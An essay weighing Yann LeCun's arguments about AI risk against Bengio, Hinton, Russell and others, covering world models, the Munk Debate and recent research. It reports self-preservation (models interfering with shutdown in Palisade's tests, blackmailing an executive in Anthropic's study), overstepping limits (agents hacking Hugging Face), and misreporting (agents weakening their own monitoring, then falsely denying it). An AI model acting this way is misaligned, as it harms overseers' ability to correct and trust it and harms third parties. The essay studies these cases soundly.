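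LeCun's case is stronger on the physical world. In July 2026 he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He argued that this is why there are still no fully self-driving cars or domestic robots. "Useless" is too strong, since engineers have built working robot controllers on top of language models that also process images. But according to *World Modeling Workshop 2026*, a Meta researcher reported that a planner based on LeCun's ideas did better on a real robot than such controllers. LeCun predicted this sort of weakness, though he describes a larger one.

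### Bengio's machine without goals

Bengio accepts much of LeCun's criticism of language models, but he wants to start with a machine that has no goals, whereas LeCun wants to build in the right goals. Both presented their designs at the Montreal workshop.

Bengio is developing a design he calls Scientist AI at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The system learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its training data records "the Earth is flat" as something a particular person wrote, not as a fact. The system has to find the best explanation for why the person wrote it, which might be that they belong to a group with false beliefs. Engineers do not reward the system for what happens after it makes a prediction, so training should not teach it to influence the world.

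Both designs contain a world model. LeCun's actor uses it to choose actions that lower the cost, whereas Bengio's basic system only answers questions.

Bengio's reason for caution also bears on LeCun's 2019 argument. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that language models pick up a drive for self-preservation by imitating human text, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards systems for success, can add instrumental goals. If he is right, a machine can acquire some of our evolved drives without evolving and without anyone deciding to build them in. LeCun noted in 2023 that language models "mimic behaviors from the training set". He can answer that this is a reason to abandon language models, but that answer doesn't show that AI in general will lack such drives.

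The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Bengio also plans to build an agent. In the short term, his predictor would estimate how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. Later, engineers could use the predictor to find the action most likely to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, which is fairly close to LeCun's planning loop.

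Bengio pays more attention to errors in the safety check. He warned that a smart agent can find actions that a weaker guardrail wrongly approves, much as Byrnes worried about a planner exploiting a critic. Bengio proposes that the predictor also estimate how reliable its prediction is, and that the action be rejected when the reliability is too low. LeCun's planner could use the same precaution. But this estimate can also be wrong, so engineers would need to test it on situations very different from the training data.

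*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticizes even the goal-free version. It points out that if someone asks how to cure cancer, the system's honest answer might include building an agent to do it. The system would have no goal of building the agent, but a person might follow its instructions.

### The jet engine comparison

LeCun has often compared AI safety to the safety of jet engines. Engineers made jet engines reliable by building, testing and improving them over many years, and he expects AI to become safe the same way. He repeated the comparison in Seoul on 12 October 2026, while rejecting calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. According to Park, he said that with appropriate safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He also said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take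 control.

If progress is gradual, weaker systems will probably show many of the faults of stronger ones while those faults are still easy to fix. LeCun is right that a lot of engineering works this way.

But the method works only if someone can fix the next version. When an engine explodes on a test stand, the engineers can examine the pieces. People might not get a second try if an AI system gained lasting control over them. Gradual progress doesn't fully remove this problem, because even a small improvement could let a system escape correction.

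Tests may also be less informative for AI than for aircraft engines. Bengio says that the most advanced AI systems can recognise tests and behave differently in them, which an engine cannot do. He regards even a 1 percent chance of disaster as unacceptable. Aviation also needed regulation as well as patience to become safe. Regulators can keep an engine off passenger aircraft until it passes its tests, so LeCun's comparison depends heavily on his condition about safety standards.

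LeCun also told the Seoul audience that engineers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Eight months earlier, in Montreal, he had said that some prompt can always defeat such training. Fine-tuning can reduce harm without being reliable, and only that weaker claim about it fits his argument for a new design.

### What AMI Labs has built

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build world models. He is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun runs it. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that the Paris company had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. In early June it had about a dozen staff and no product.

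The company's work builds on the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which LeCun proposed in the 2022 paper. A JEPA turns a video into a more abstract description and predicts how that description will change, rather than predicting every pixel. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking each molecule.

Two preprints from LeCun's research circle appeared in late May. One gives a formal proof about JEPA's training target, and the other presents a benchmark on which current world models were brittle. In September, Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software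 for doctors.

The best demonstration of the planning loop so far is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot data. It could move a robot arm to within about 4 centimetres of a target position without training for that task. To choose an action, it tried out many possible movements in its world model and picked the one whose predicted result was closest to an image of the goal. Its only objective was to minimise that distance, so the experiment tested LeCun's planning method but not his guardrails.

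## From 2023, public alarm and agents that broke their limits

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after LeCun posted his plan. By the summer of 2023, the two researchers who had shared the Turing Award with him were publicly warning that people might lose control of AI, and LeCun thought both were wrong.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began giving interviews about an "existential threat" to humanity. The more he used ChatGPT, the more uneasy he became, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023). He told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, but added, "I think they soon may be" (West, *AI won't destroy jobs forever, says Meta scientist*, 2023).

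Hinton gave the BBC two further reasons. Thousands of copies of a digital network can learn separately and instantly share what they learn, whereas people have to teach each other slowly. He also worried that someone would let machines set their own subgoals, and that one of these might be to get more power. Russell had defended this second idea, known as instrumental convergence, against LeCun in 2019.

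LeCun told The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, why he thought his old friend Hinton had changed his mind. Hinton used to think human-level AI was 50 to 100 years away, LeCun said, and now thought it might be 20, so he had suddenly started to consider consequences that others had been considering for years. This may well explain the timing, but it doesn't address the argument about subgoals, which doesn't depend on how soon the machines arrive.

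Yoshua Bengio told The Hub that recent progress had changed his mind too. He was struck that the advances "were not even scientific" but came from more computing power and more data. He thought GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was not dangerous by itself and still lacked some ingredients of human thought. But many people were working on those ingredients, and he thought they might need only a few years. He would have worried even if it took 20, given how little the world had done about climate change in several decades.

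Bengio feared misuse as well as loss of control. If powerful AI became easy to get, he thought it almost certain that someone would give it harmful instructions, through malice or misunderstanding. He told Fortune (2026) that at first he "had no notion of how we could fix the problem", but that his work at LawZero had since made him much more confident.

### What LeCun said in reply

At a Meta event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun told the BBC that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". He also repeated his book's argument almost word for word, calling the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines" (Digital Trends, *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*). Many people outside the field disagreed with him. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported the remark alongside a survey.

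At the same event, according to Kahn (2023) in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, LeCun was confident that people "are not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. Sandboxes are closed computing environments meant to isolate a program. This was the 2019 argument about safeguards, now with a specific safeguard that later events would test.

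The French magazine Le Point had already published a debate between LeCun and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, titled *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence* (Grallet and Pons, 2023). Harari had signed an open letter in support of a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Harari argued that AI is the first tool that can make decisions. A person decides whether to use a knife for murder or surgery, but an algorithm that Facebook had set to maximise traffic could discover that hatred keeps people on the site. Going further than Russell had in 2019, he said he believed the algorithms had helped elect Donald Trump, and that fixing them could not reverse the result. LeCun replied, as he had to Russell, that Facebook had measured the effect and changed the algorithm, and that Harari was describing the company as it was in about 2015. But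 whether or not Harari was right about that election, correcting an algorithm's objective doesn't undo the harm it has already caused.

Earlier in the debate, LeCun had said that Facebook once asked democratic governments to define acceptable content, and only the French government responded. Harari took this as evidence that societies need years to understand a new technology, which was his reason for wanting to slow down. LeCun supported certification for AI products but not a pause in research. He said the case for a pause assumed that a superintelligent system would take over the minute someone turned it on.

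He also told Le Point that machines that can plan would have something like emotions, because emotions often involve anticipating an outcome. Fear, for example, makes people look for a way out of danger. He did not discuss whether such a machine might fear being switched off.

### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Bengio debated in Toronto on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against. The Hub interviewed all four beforehand.

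Tegmark described three routes to disaster: an AI system pursuing a badly chosen goal, a person using AI to kill as many people as possible, and competition. In the third, companies that keep human managers lose to companies that don't, armies and governments face the same pressure, and people gradually lose control of events. LeCun's argument about dominance doesn't address this scenario, because it doesn't require machines to want anything.

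Bengio relied on instrumental convergence. He thought an AI system trying to survive might also try to control its surroundings and to please or fool the people in them.

Melanie Mitchell came closest to LeCun's projection argument. She said that today's systems have no desires and that people can't help reading human qualities into anything that uses language. Her example was a report that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA and lied to him. She found that a person had suggested using a worker and had done all the typing. But she saw no sign that AI would soon replace people in all areas, while LeCun expected machines to surpass human intelligence.

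LeCun brought back the orangutans, and said engineers would build machines "to be subservient to us". The 2019 idea of a second machine to neutralise the first returned in a broader form: bad actors would have powerful AI, but the good people were more numerous and better funded, so theirs would be more powerful. Three of his arguments were new or much more developed:

- Nobody will switch on a superintelligence one day by surprise. Engineers will start with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox, and improve them step by step.
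- If AI turns out to be unsafe, people won't build it. LeCun pointed to the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, including Project Orion, which engineers abandoned as too dangerous.
- Chatbots such as ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe", but they will disappear within five years because something more controllable will replace them.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because governments as well as sensible engineers stopped Project Orion, a plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. A major reason it ended was the 1963 treaty that banned such explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The five-year bet runs until mid-2028. At the end of 2026, language models still power the leading chatbots and agents.

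LeCun said he had thought a lot about how to make AI safe and had found a potential solution, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

About 67 percent of the audience supported the motion before the debate. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing against it, which would leave 64 percent in favour, and names LeCun and Melanie Mitchell as the winners. Another account puts the final figure at 61 percent. The voting system failed on the night, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and those who replied may not have been typical of the audience.

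Even a perfect count would be weak evidence of who argued better, because the larger side has more people to lose. If 9 percent of each side had switched, support would have fallen from 67 percent to 0.91 × 67 + 0.09 × 33 ≈ 64 percent, although the two teams had been equally persuasive. In any case, most of the audience still thought AI posed an existential threat.

### Would a real system resist shutdown?

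In 2019, LeCun and Russell were arguing about a robot that didn't exist. By 2025 researchers could try something similar with real language models.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published the first results of its shutdown experiment in May 2025. It gave each model a computer and a short series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model had enough access to interfere with the shutdown mechanism, and Palisade counted how often it did. Palisade ran the experiment with and without an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down".

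| Model | Runs with interference, told to allow shutdown | Runs with interference, not told |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 7 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

When told to allow shutdown, OpenAI's codex-mini interfered with it in 12 of 100 runs, more often than o3 did. These results look a lot like Russell's coffee robot example, because the task was trivial and some models protected themselves although nobody had asked them to.

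Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and weren't told which mattered more. The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning and found that it treated the maths as the main goal. When they added a statement that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, stopped interfering with the shutdown.

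Palisade published a follow-up in September 2025, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, which covered newer models. Clearer instructions reduced the interference but did not always eliminate it, and the interference rate reached 97 percent in some conditions. Wording that evoked self-preservation also changed the results. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

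The ambiguity explanation is convincing for many of these runs, and it counts against the idea that the models were afraid to die. It counts much less against Russell's argument, because his robot resists being switched off in order to finish its task, not out of fear. LeCun can take comfort from how simple the fix was, since one sentence stopped the interference in three models. But somebody had to realise that the sentence was necessary, and Palisade's first version of it wasn't enough.

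### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published a harsher test, *Agentic Misalignment*. It put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company, usually with an instruction to pursue a harmless goal, such as helping American industry compete. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Telling the models not to do this sort of thing lowered the rates, but not to zero.

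Anthropic also varied the reasons a model might have for blackmail. When the emails said that the replacement would pursue the same goal, blackmail became much rarer. Instrumental convergence predicts this, because a model has less reason to protect itself if its successor will do the same job. The goal doesn't explain the blackmail that remained, which better fits Bengio's suggestion that models pick up self-preservation by imitating human writing. Under either explanation, nobody had deliberately built in the behaviour, whereas LeCun had argued in 2019 that machines would lack such drives unless somebody built them in.

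The main objection is that the models were role-playing. An affair and a deadline in the same inbox read like the setup for a thriller, and Anthropic acknowledged that a model might be inclined to use every detail it was given. It also said it had seen no such misconduct in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was a test. One might expect the opposite pattern from a model acting out a story, though a model's statements about its beliefs are not a reliable guide to them.

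*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism. It compares research on scheming AI to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and saw human abilities that weren't there. This is a more careful version of LeCun's charge that people project human traits onto machines. It is a good reason to want control conditions, which the variations in Anthropic's study partly provide.

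Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never misbehaved in these tests. Training can evidently reduce the problem. But the model also recognised many of the tests as tests, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

### Leaky sandboxes

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, without a person directing the attack. LeCun discussed this and other incidents in a Fortune interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. In his view, they should have been in sandboxes, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs didn't understand cybersecurity.

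He had some support. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management". An OpenAI safety researcher had also named weak cybersecurity as one of the main ways AI might do great harm.

LeCun's reply fits part of his old argument well. He explains the attack without assuming that the machine wanted to dominate people or hated them, and better sandboxes would presumably have stopped it.

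But Russell never said that the machine would hate people. The danger he described was that a system would do damage because the damage was useful for an ordinary job. OpenAI presumably didn't ask its agents to break into another company, so LeCun must mean that they were carrying out some task and that breaking in helped. In 2019 LeCun had said that the danger Russell described would matter only in a "fantasy world", but he was now explaining a real event by something close to it.

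The reply also fits poorly with his confidence in the people who build AI. In a 2016 post that he marked as not entirely serious, he wrote that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design", along with no regard for safety. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. In 2023 LeCun was counting on sandboxes to contain powerful systems until they were safe. Three years later, he said that one of the world's leading AI companies had designed its sandboxes horribly.

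LeCun can fairly answer that a hacked company falls far short of a takeover. The 2023 remark was about giving systems "infinite power", and OpenAI's agents had nothing close to that. Eleven days after the Fortune interview appeared, he told an audience in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, as Park reported. The July attack might even be the kind of survivable failure that engineers learn from. How reassuring that is depends on whether companies fix such faults before they build much stronger agents.

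On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two cases that are harder to attribute to a poorly secured sandbox. Its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

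LeCun could reply that monitoring is also badly designed if an agent can weaken it, and he'd have a point. But "exactly what they've been asked to do" is a poor description of an agent that takes a routine instruction as permission to weaken its oversight and then gives a false account of what it did. The closest match in the 2019 debate is the robot that shields its off switch. Neither case shows that the agents wanted power. They may only have been too persistent, but that is enough to make a system harder to supervise.

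Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who was in charge of transparency on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate the way nuclear plants do. LeCun has long said that careful engineering will make AI as safe as jet travel, but Robinson's argument implies that the labs don't yet work that carefully.

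### Who has an agenda?

LeCun thinks many of his opponents are biased. He told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and said he meant effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and has put a lot of money and effort into work on the risks of AI. LeCun called it "super toxic" and said its followers in AI labs suffer from a "paranoia" that leads to bad decisions.

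He was even harsher about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling him "deluded" and "crazy". Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement. LeCun accused Amodei of playing down his ties to the funder while being "totally into it".

Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views. Forlini notes that Amodei and many of Anthropic's founding staff have been sympathetic to the movement's ideas and have attended its events. The link is real, but it doesn't show whether Amodei is wrong. It also can't easily explain the warnings of Hinton, who gave up a job at Google before speaking out.

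LeCun's second explanation for the warnings is money. In 2023 he said that companies backing licences for large AI models wanted to quash competition from start-ups and open-source developers. In May 2026, talking mainly about predictions of mass unemployment, he told Fortune (2026) that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Yet in October he called talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If the warnings are such bad marketing, the desire to sell products is a weaker explanation for them, though executives can misjudge their own interests.

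The same questions apply to LeCun. When he attacked licensing in 2023, he worked for Meta, which was giving away many of its AI models and stood to lose from strict rules on releasing them. Kahn thought it was probably no coincidence that LeCun's position suited his employer. Kahn also recalled that Meta had meant to restrict its LLaMA language model to selected researchers, but that the whole model quickly leaked online, a small example of a safeguard failing at LeCun's own company.

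LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). He now has a motive to exaggerate the faults of language models as well as to play down the danger of AI in general, because he gains if customers and investors decide that language models are unreliable and that his alternative is safe. But he was making the argument about evolution and dominance in 2016, long before he had a company to promote, though he already worked for Facebook.
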